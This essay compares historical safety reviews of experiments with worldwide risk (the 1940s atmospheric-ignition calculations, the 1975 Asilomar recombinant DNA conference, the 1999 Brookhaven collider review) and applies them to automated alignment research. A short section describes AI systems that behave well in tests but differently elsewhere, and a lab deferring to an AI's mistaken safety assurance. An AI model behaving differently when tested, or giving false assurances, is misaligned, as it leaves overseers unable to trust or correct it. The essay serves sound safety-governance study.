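# Reviews of laboratory experiments with worldwide risk, and what they offer for reviewing automated alignment research

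## What a review of a worldwide-risk experiment is for

A worldwide-risk experiment is work in one or a few laboratories whose worst imagined outcome would harm people everywhere, most of whom had no say in it. Scientists have had to decide about such work only a few times. Molecular biologists faced the problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. Physicists faced it in 1999, when press reports led people to ask whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State could destroy the Earth, and again when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built a larger one. Virologists faced it in 2012, after experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Each time, somebody organised a safety review, an assessment before or during the work of whether anyone can rule out the worst outcome. The biologists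 and the virologists also each agreed to a moratorium, a temporary halt to a defined kind of experiment.

Engineers make most dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. After a boiler bursts or an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a comparison of five cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains that this method can fail because a bad enough result would leave no survivors to observe it. Reviewers therefore have to work out by argument, before the experiment, what investigators elsewhere learn from the wreckage.

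The people best able to make that argument are often the ones who want the experiment to go ahead. They gain the discovery, the career or, in wartime, the weapon, and they bear no more of the risk than anyone else. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, objected to this arrangement in a paper about colliders, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He complained that a facility's managers choose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists' personal criteria then determine how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. He also warned that the public may reasonably see such a review as public relations. It therefore matters whether reviewers can reach an unwelcome conclusion and whether that conclusion has any effect. The second is the review's stopping power, its ability to prevent or halt the work it examines.

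### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

The first such danger that scientists seriously examined, as far as Kent could tell, came from the atomic bomb. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, printed a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe, an authority on the fusion reactions that power stars, described how the concern arose. In 1942, Bethe, Edward Teller and others were meeting at Berkeley to study the theory of the bomb. Teller was already thinking about a second kind of weapon, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. He asked whether heat that could ignite a tank of heavy hydrogen could also ignite the nitrogen in the air.

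The idea alarmed J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. He took a train to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, at Compton's holiday house on a lake in Michigan. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer.

The best-known version of the argument is in a secret Los Alamos report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the first test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) outlines it clearly. The argument is an energy budget, because burning can spread through the atmosphere only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it.

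The air gains heat when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into other nuclei, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three authors assumed a rate they expected to be too high, treating each nucleus as a target of its full geometric size. The air loses heat when the hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

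Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. When it is above 1, the reaction dies out. They found it above 1 at every temperature, though it shrinks as the air gets hotter. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comment Horgan printed, put its lowest value at only about 1.6, which the three found a little uncomfortable given the uncertainties. That minimum occurs at tens of billions of degrees, while Bethe (1946), in a public article, put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about one million degrees. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also considered a bomb large enough to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to the dangerous temperature. In that case more energy would be lost, because electrons would transfer energy to the light passing through the hot region.

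As Kent notes, they accepted that the burning might spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

### Three in a million

The number now attached to this episode comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton, published in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone on with the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in one million. According to her account, the calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued.

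AI Impacts found no other documented attempt by anyone on the project to set a limit. The group also calculated the expected deaths the limit implied, meaning the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. With a world population of about 2.3 billion in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Whether that was acceptable depends on what one thinks the bomb was for, and Compton believed he was in a race with Nazi Germany. Even so, Buck quoted him as preferring "the slavery of the Nazis" to a chance of ending mankind. Kent later made the same calculation for the collider at Brookhaven.

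Bethe rejected the number. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as a warning about nuclear weapons, and Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent asked him about the number through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

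Kent searched the 1946 report for a possible source of the three-in-a-million figure. He found nothing resembling a risk estimate and no result from which anyone could derive one. The safety factor cannot provide one either. A value of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60 per cent if the theory and its inputs are right, but it does not measure how likely they are to be wrong.

It is less clear whether Compton ever gave the figure. Kent thinks he probably did, because he never corrected the record, as he would have if he had been wrongly accused of risking the planet. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, is more doubtful. Many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which made Ball wonder how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton completely. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. If so, Compton,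 the one person said to have set a limit, had no analysis to compare it with.

Bethe was right about the physics, and every later calculation has agreed with him. But his "impossible" was a slightly different claim from the one a decision-maker needed in 1945. Wiescher and Langanke point out that without measured fusion rates, nobody could strictly exclude ignition before the first test. Bethe's answer, set out in 1946, was that the energies involved were lower than those physicists routinely used in the laboratory, and that the theory for extrapolating downwards had passed every experimental check. Even when he allowed for the strongest possible resonance, a sharp peak in the reaction rate at a particular energy, the result fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten. This is a strong case, but it depends on trusting a theory. The reviewers of later experiments also had to argue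 for trusting a theory, often a weaker one.

### Six questions

The bomb physicists had no committee and issued no public verdict before the test, but their handling of the problem raises six questions that apply to every later review.

1. Who convened the review? Nobody did so formally. Teller raised the worry, Oppenheimer carried it up to Compton, and colleagues did the sums. According to AI Impacts, one scientist later grumbled that the matter had got into a document that went to Washington, after which officials kept noticing it and sending the question back down.

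2. Who judged? The people building the bomb did. Teller had first raised the danger, helped write the report that dismissed it, and was the chief advocate of the far larger weapon to which the question would next apply. Wartime secrecy kept everyone else out. AI Impacts writes that the public heard nothing until many years later, but Bethe's article of March 1946 mentions "much public discussion", so the subject was in the open within a year of the first test. The Los Alamos report itself stayed classified until 1973.

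3. On what evidence? The main evidence was nuclear theory, with deliberately pessimistic inputs. Bethe added an argument from nature. The elements abundant in air and water are abundant in stars as well, and if they reacted readily at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, stars would already have used them up. He treated this as supporting evidence only, because the temperatures inside stars were themselves a product of theory. The Brookhaven reviewers would put much more weight on an argument of the same type.

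4. Against what threshold? The only candidate is Compton's, which reached print fourteen years after the test. Kent's proposal for future cases is that society should agree on an acceptable bound well before a risky experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

5. With what stopping power? Buck portrayed Compton as ready to abandon the project. He ran one of its laboratories, under the authority of the army, and since the calculations came out favourably nobody found out whether he could have stopped it.

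6. Was the question reopened? It was, several times, and here the weapons scientists did better than one might expect. Bethe wrote in 1946 that bombs of present construction were safe "by enormous margins", but that each improved design would need its own detailed examination before a test. In 1951, ahead of the first hydrogen bomb, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, and Breit's group reached essentially the same conclusion. Around the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the data. Their measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

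Dudley's article prompted a government official to ask the Livermore weapons laboratory to review the risk again. Its director replied with *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The Livermore team had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, more than seven times the size of the largest bomb ever detonated, with the nitrogen reaction rate set far above any plausible value. The burning died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. Batzel concluded that ignition of the air or the sea is "completely impossible".

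The risk in each case was worldwide, but the reviews also differed in how international they were. The bomb calculation was one country's wartime secret. The biologists' moratorium began with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, and the main American funder of medical research made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. The director of Brookhaven picked the panel that reviewed the laboratory's collider. CERN answers to several governments, and the consultations on H5N1 took place under the World Health Organization.

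### Alignment research done by AI systems

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers train a system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can produce a system that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. Alignment research looks for training methods that avoid this, and for ways to tell whether a method has worked. In automated alignment research, AI systems do much or all of this work, including proposing experiments, running them and judging the results.

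Deferral means accepting an AI system's judgment on an alignment question without people checking it independently. A researcher defers if she accepts a system's report that a new training method is safe because checking it would take her team three months. If the system suggests an experiment and she runs it and reads the data herself, she is not deferring. Automated research does not require deferral, but the more work the systems produce, the harder it is for people to check all of it.

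People look for precedents because an error in automated alignment research could also reach everyone. Suppose a laboratory accepts an AI system's assurance that a training method is sound, and the assurance is wrong. It uses the method on its next system, gives that system a larger share of the research, and releases it to users around the world. Its staff may be slow to notice the mistake, because they would rely on the same kind of system to find it. People disagree about how likely this is to end in catastrophe. In late 2023 AI Impacts collected estimates that ran from about 1 per cent, for a catastrophic AI takeover, to near certainty that a powerful system built with the techniques of the time would kill everyone. The group also noted that AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the risk. Los Alamos had a tested theory of the nucleus to calculate with, but alignment researchers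 are closer to the position of the biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and, as one of them later admitted, had no data to base the decision on.

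## The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, 1975

The biologists' moratorium of 1974 covered two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months. It ended at a four-day meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, where about 150 people agreed on rules for starting again. "Asilomar" is now shorthand for scientists regulating themselves, and people have called for new Asilomars on stem cells and artificial intelligence. The original meeting had the narrower task of deciding how a laboratory could work with a new kind of bacterium without letting it out.

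### Joining DNA from different organisms

In the late 1960s biologists discovered restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at specific points. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an especially useful one, EcoRI. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, then found that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever its source. A piece of toad DNA, for example, will join to a piece of bacterial DNA to form recombinant DNA.

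Researchers let bacteria copy a joined molecule to get enough of it to study. They splice the foreign DNA into a vector, a carrier that a bacterium copies along with its own genes. The vector is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, or a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. The usual host was *E. coli*, mostly the strain K-12, which came from a patient at Stanford's hospital in the 1920s.

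*E. coli* also lives in the human intestine, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a researcher grew a tumour-virus gene in *E. coli* and accidentally swallowed some of the culture, surviving bacteria might pass the gene to others in the gut, and those might spread to people who had never been near the laboratory. A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance might spread the same way. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Cambridge in England, compared the danger with that of driving and warned that in biology "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious" (quoted in Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*).

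Laboratory habits made such an accident easy to imagine. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes researchers handling viruses on open benches and sucking cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them. Many had come to biology from other sciences and had little training in handling dangerous microbes.

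### From one halted experiment to a moratorium

Berg planned one of the experiments that caused the alarm. He wanted to find out whether SV40, a monkey virus, could carry a bacterial gene into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine. According to Yi (2025), Mertz began work on the virus in December 1970, using techniques that Berg had suggested, and proposed putting the hybrid DNA into bacteria. She described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that he was about to put tumour-virus genes into a bacterium that grows in the human gut.

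Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and that autumn he told his co-workers to postpone the step involving *E. coli*. They went on to build the hybrid molecule but never put it into the bacterium. He also asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, which took place at Asilomar in January 1973. About 100 scientists attended, almost all of them American, and they found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Several million people had received the contaminated polio vaccine, and the available figures suggested no change in cancer rates.

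At that meeting Francis Black of Yale argued that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, answered that the dead might include people who had no connection to the work and would get no credit for it. The rules from the 1975 conference gave no number for acceptable risk.

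Boyer and Stanley Cohen, another Stanford researcher, soon showed how easy the new method was by cutting two plasmids with EcoRI, joining them and putting the result into *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small, informal scientific meetings. Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The chairs gave them about half an hour on the last morning. The participants who had not yet left voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish their request. On Singer's suggestion, the Academy asked Berg, who did this kind of research himself, to lead the committee.

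By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some of the scientists asking planned the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. On 17 April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if the group had "any guts at all" it would tell people not to do the experiments, and by the end of the day the group had decided to tell them.

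The committee released its letter in July 1974, with eleven signatures that included those of Boyer and Cohen. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1 meant building new plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or an antibiotic resistance that their strain did not already have, or that combined resistances in a way not found in nature.
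- Type 2 meant joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They also advised caution in cloning animal DNA, asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that a pause would delay or even end some worthwhile research.

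In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, an essay for the Nobel Prize website, Berg (2004) wrote that scientists universally observed the moratorium despite widespread dismay about it. Grace (2015) reached the same conclusion in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There is some direct evidence from Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, who told the signatories that he was stopping Type 1 experiments already under way and sent hundreds of copies of his pledge to colleagues. But the letter provided for no inspections, so "universally" can only mean that no breach came to light. It could hardly cover secret work, and Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had recently begun a hidden biological weapons programme in which Soviet scientists who came to Asilomar took part.

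### Four days in February

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson mentions twelve foreign countries in his text, but his list of participants includes fifteen, among them the Soviet Union, Poland, Japan and Israel. He lists sixteen journalists, from outlets including *Nature*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and *Rolling Stone*. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

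Berg settled the final invitation list. Most guests were doing recombinant work or planning to. The guests also included a few lawyers, officials and company scientists. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later complained that nobody had invited ecologists with a global view. On the first morning David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, told the audience that if it could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

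Three working groups brought reports. The group on plasmids and phages proposed a long and strict classification of experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of intestinal infection, asked its members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little. Watson, who had signed the letter that began the moratorium, then called for ending it without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

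Brenner did the most to advance the discussion. He asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried no hazard at all. That afternoon he led a session on resuming the work with bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This approach became known as biological containment, as distinct from physical containment by cabinets, filters and doors. A group of phage specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer vector by morning.

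Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, changed the rules with a minority report that only he signed. The working group on animal viruses thought existing safety guidelines for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments, but Lewis's report would have allowed the work only once safer vectors existed. By the next day the group had accepted that both physical and biological containment were needed. The final statement adopted most of Lewis's position for experiments with whole virus genomes.

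On the third morning, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. Its signatories, who included molecular biologists, wrote that their profession could not regulate this research wisely on its own. They wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a part in the decision. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The lawyers spoke that evening. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told the scientists that some regulation was necessary, that it might restrict them, and that government would insist on a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained how people harmed by an experiment might sue for negligence or under strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. He also suggested that the US Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over their laboratories. In Fredrickson's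 account, this alarmed the scientists and united them. It also gave them a selfish reason to agree on something, since other people would write the rules if they did not.

The organising committee spent the night drafting a statement and presented it at 8.30 the next morning, with the meeting due to end at noon. Berg hoped to reach agreement without formal votes, but Brenner proposed a show of hands on one sentence, which said that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority raised their hands. Amendments and complaints filled the rest of the morning. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document, while Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. About four people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Two others, Kourilsky and Waclaw Szybalski,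 later said that they had also voted no.

The participants approved a provisional text. The committee then revised it in light of the votes and written comments, dropped a section that the meeting had not reached, and put an outline of possible ways to monitor compliance in an appendix. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes the conference as extending the moratorium, but the published statement replaced the moratorium with conditions and left only a short list of experiments deferred.

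### The containment rule

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the principles that researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It describes four levels of containment, each of which includes the precautions of the levels below it.

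| Level | Intended for | Physical barriers | Bacteria and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experiments with hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; plugged or mechanical pipettes; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New types of organism that, on the available information, are not appreciably more harmful or harder to treat | No pipetting by mouth; entry for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
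| Moderate | Experiments that might produce a significantly harmful agent | Gloves; cabinets for transfers; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure that draws air inwards | Only those with an appreciably impaired ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Experiments that might produce severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of all air and waste | Only rigorously tested ones that cannot grow outside the laboratory |

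Under the conference's guidelines, a researcher first considers the source of the DNA. Exchanges between bacteria that already swap genes in nature need only minimal containment. DNA from cold-blooded animals such as toads can be put into bacteria under low containment if it does not make a dangerous product. DNA from mammals and birds needs moderate containment and weakened bacteria, because it is more likely to carry viruses that infect people. The guidelines also list experiments that nobody should do yet: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that can make a harmful product.

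Berg's halted experiment shows how the scheme works. He had wanted to join SV40 DNA to phage DNA and put the combined DNA into *E. coli*.

1. The moratorium letter had put this in Type 2, so between July 1974 and February 1975 the answer was no.
2. Under the new scheme, the researcher first checks the deferred list. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, but nobody had shown that it harmed people, and the statement deals with tumour viruses separately. A small-scale experiment is therefore not deferred.
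3. The source is an animal virus. Whole virus genomes, or segments that do not qualify for easier treatment, need a moderate-risk laboratory.
4. They also need a bacterium and a vector that demonstrably grow poorly outside the laboratory. The organisers expected these "in the near future", so a researcher with only ordinary K-12 would have to wait, even with the right laboratory.
5. A researcher who did not want to wait could purify a segment of SV40 and show that it did not make cells cancerous. That segment could go into existing vectors straight away, still in a moderate-risk laboratory. Once safer vectors arrived, the work could move down to the low level.

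The scheme gave researchers a reason to make their experiments safer, since using a weaker bacterium or better-understood DNA meant fewer restrictions. Its weak point was the first step, estimating the risk. Berg and colleagues wrote that this would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they presented the assigned levels as interim, to be raised or lowered with experience. Fredrickson thinks the working group on animal DNA had applied its own elaborate version of the levels arbitrarily. Nobody knew how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory, or whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Berg and colleagues also asked researchers to test their weakened bacteria rigorously before relying on them.

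### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The scheme was only advisory until NIH adopted it. On 28 February 1975, the day after the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued detailed guidelines on 23 June 1976, which again set out four levels of laboratory. Researchers who broke them risked losing their NIH money. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, federal agencies used their regulatory powers to hold the few private laboratories in the field to the same rules, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them.

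This gave the review some power to stop experiments, but the biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it. Between 1976 and 1979 members of Congress introduced twelve bills that would have put the rules into law, but none passed. Fredrickson, then director of NIH, preferred guidelines because his agency could revise them more easily than Congress could amend a statute.

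In 1977, participants at a meeting in Falmouth concluded that there was no serious danger of *E. coli* K-12 becoming an epidemic organism. The plasmid group had brought calculations to Asilomar that suggested the same, but Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for participants to reflect on them. NIH did not substantially relax its guidelines until the end of 1978. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979, easing the requirements for work with *E. coli* and making researchers' own institutions responsible for interpreting and enforcing the rules. Grace found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

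### Overestimated, and still prudent

Berg came to agree with the sceptics who had doubted the danger. Berg (1995) wrote that millions of experiments had taken place without incident, and by 2004 he put the number in the hundreds of millions. He knew of no documented harm to public health from recombinant DNA. Biologists had also learned that genes move between species in nature, which weakened the idea that the experiments crossed a barrier never crossed before.

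A clean record under strict containment would prove little, since the containment might have prevented an accident. The record after 1979 is stronger evidence, because NIH had loosened the rules and the number of experiments was growing enormously. However, it doesn't cover everything the organisers feared. For instance, researchers did not routinely clone the most dangerous pathogens in open laboratories.

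Berg did not regret the pause. He thought that scientists had benefited in the long run from being frank and cautious when they had so little evidence. Fredrickson similarly would judge the conference without counting the absence of disasters or the later medical benefits, since nobody there could have known of either. This seems right as a test of the decision in 1975. The pause delayed some experiments for about seven months, and nobody could then quantify the hazard it was meant to address. The more serious mistake, if there was one, was keeping strict rules until the end of 1978, by which time there was evidence against them.

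### A model, an overreaction or a closed shop

Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, has described three competing ways of remembering Asilomar: as a model of ethical self-government, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist exercise that shut people out (*A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Rice Magazine).

Watson became the best-known voice for the second view. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. By 1977 the controversy had left Berg with hardly any time for research. Work in the higher categories needed special laboratories, which were scarce. But Watson's case relies largely on how things turned out. Singer asked Watson for new evidence in 1975, and Fredrickson records no answer.

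Critics who consider the meeting exclusionary object, among other things, to the subjects it left out. The organisers kept the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of the technology off the agenda. GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops, notes that the historian Charles Weiner drew attention to this narrowness. Cobb adds that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a central technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly.

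Berg replied that altered crops and gene therapy were still far in the future, while laboratories were already planning the dangerous experiments. He said three days were barely enough to cover those, and others could take up the remaining topics as they became pressing. On weapons, Grace cites Baltimore's later view that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than artificial ones. These are reasonable answers to a complaint about the agenda, but the containment rule could not have helped with weapons, because it relied on researchers wanting to keep their organisms in the laboratory.

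A harder complaint is about who made the decisions. In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's real legacy is scientists governing themselves to secure both public trust and their own autonomy. He grants that this may win public acquiescence for a while, but thinks it has eventually bred distrust.

Berg thought the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the danger themselves, against their own interests. Reporters made up more than a tenth of the participants and were free to describe every quarrel once the meeting ended. The scientists also reached agreement quickly, before opposition could harden. But Berg accepted that the method would fail on questions such as embryo research, where people disagree about values and have money at stake.

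Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, support the critics on one point, because public participation there did not produce the ban that many scientists feared. In June 1976 the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opened a hearing on recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT, and the city then set up a review board under threat of a complete ban. That autumn the board held public meetings twice a week, at which scientists had to explain their plans to people outside the field. The process took months and was sometimes unpleasant. In February 1977 the city adopted an ordinance. Residents wanted a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal rules, and the research continued. Cambridge later became one of the centres of the biotechnology industry. The board did, however, already have federal rules to debate, and those had come out of Asilomar.

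### The 2025 anniversary and mirror life

In February 2025 Campos and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for the Spirit of Asilomar meeting. Cobb, who took part, says the organisers deliberately tried to correct the 1975 guest list. A fifth of the participants were younger researchers, and the group also included social scientists, activists, Indigenous people, and people from Africa, South America and China. The meeting had five broad themes, including biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biology, and the release of engineered organisms into the environment.

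The wider membership had drawbacks. The 1975 conference had dealt with one question and held one vote. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties", or requests for consideration, and published any that about 30 participants endorsed. Participants said little about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, or about the genetic modification of embryos. Cobb says the organisers had not wanted these gaps and had specifically drawn attention to gain-of-function work.

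Some of the new proposals don't fit the old rule, because containment levels don't help with organisms that are meant to be released. Greenfieldboyce (2025), reporting on the meeting for NPR, the US public radio network, described engineered bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks.

Mirror life raises a different problem, because scientists raised the alarm before anyone could build it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Chemists can make some molecules of the opposite hand, which may be useful against infection. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell made of such molecules. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and other natural enemies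 that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to control it. Cobb recounts that dozens of leading researchers published a warning that mirror microbes could be devastating and that we would have no defence against them.

In 1974 Berg's committee was trying to stop experiments that other laboratories were already planning with materials they could request by post. With mirror life there is still time to argue about whether anyone should try, and Cobb thinks the argument should happen now, before companies have invested in the technology. One of the 2025 entreaties rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. But participants were still debating whether to seek a ban or rules for responsible research, who should decide, and how to enforce the decision, and Cobb did not think the meeting had settled these questions when he published his account in September 2025.

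## The Brookhaven collider review, 1999

The biologists at Asilomar could make a hazardous experiment safer by using weaker bacteria or a better-sealed laboratory, but the physicists at Brookhaven in 1999 could not rely on containment. If their new collider made a particle that consumes ordinary matter, no wall would hold it, because walls are made of ordinary matter. Their safety review had to show that the collider could not make such a particle, and critics later asked how sure the reviewers needed to be.

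### A magazine article and its readers

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), on Long Island, New York, sends gold nuclei (gold atoms stripped of their electrons) in opposite directions around a 3.9-kilometre ring at 99.995 per cent of the speed of light, then collides them head-on. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016), a law article about hazardous government research, gives the temperature of the collisions as 4 trillion degrees Celsius, a quarter of a million times hotter than the centre of the Sun. At that heat, the protons and neutrons in the nuclei break up into quarks, the particles they consist of, and gluons, which bind quarks together. Physicists built RHIC to recreate this state, called a quark-gluon plasma, because they think the whole universe was in it during its first microsecond.

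In March 1999, shortly before the first beams, *Scientific American* described the project in an article, "A Little Big Bang", that alarmed some readers. Michael Cogill of British Columbia feared that physicists might irreversibly change the nature of things. Walter Wagner had calculated that RHIC lacked the energy to make a miniature black hole, but he knew he might be wrong and asked whether the collider was "for certain below the threshold". The magazine asked Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a future Nobel laureate, to reply.

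In the July issue Wilczek dismissed the black hole as an "incredible" scenario but raised another danger, "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, tiny lumps of a new and stable form of matter. A strangelet might turn the matter around it into more of itself, like "ice-9", a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes the world's oceans. Wilczek thought this implausible too, because strangelets, if they exist, "are not aggressive" and would start out very small. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, a history of such alarms, the nuclear theorist Kapusta (2008) doubts that this comforted anyone who was worried.

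On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London published "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". It reported that John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, had appointed a committee to investigate whether anything could go disastrously wrong. The members were Wilczek, Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale.

One earlier review of this kind took place in January 1978, when a committee at Berkeley spent a day and a half on whether an accelerator there could make a superdense form of nuclear matter that would absorb everything around it. The members decided that it could not, partly because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without any such effect. They wrote this up on a single page. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy, the director's office had no record of it. The Brookhaven committee published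 its reasoning and numbers, so outsiders could check them.

### Black holes and a new vacuum

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways in which the collider might cause a catastrophe: a black hole, a change in the vacuum and a strangelet. They first corrected a misunderstanding about energy, which has to be concentrated in a tiny volume to trigger something new. A collision of two gold nuclei at RHIC would involve more total energy than any earlier accelerator collision, but far less than a batter hitting a fastball. Other machines had already produced more energetic collisions between individual quarks. RHIC was new because hundreds of quarks would collide at once, over a larger volume.

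A black hole forms when a mass occupies so small a space that light cannot escape. To see how close RHIC would come, the committee calculated the ratio 2GM/Rc², which reaches 1 when a black hole forms. Here M is the mass, R the size of the region holding it, G Newton's gravitational constant and c the speed of light. The committee assumed that all the energy of a collision was packed into the smallest region that the colliding nuclei define, and got a ratio of 10⁻²². Kapusta's later figures make the ratio even smaller. These results rule out a black hole if the standard theory of gravity holds at such small distances. Johnson notes that advances in string theory later undermined the theoretical assumptions behind Wilczek's dismissal of black holes.

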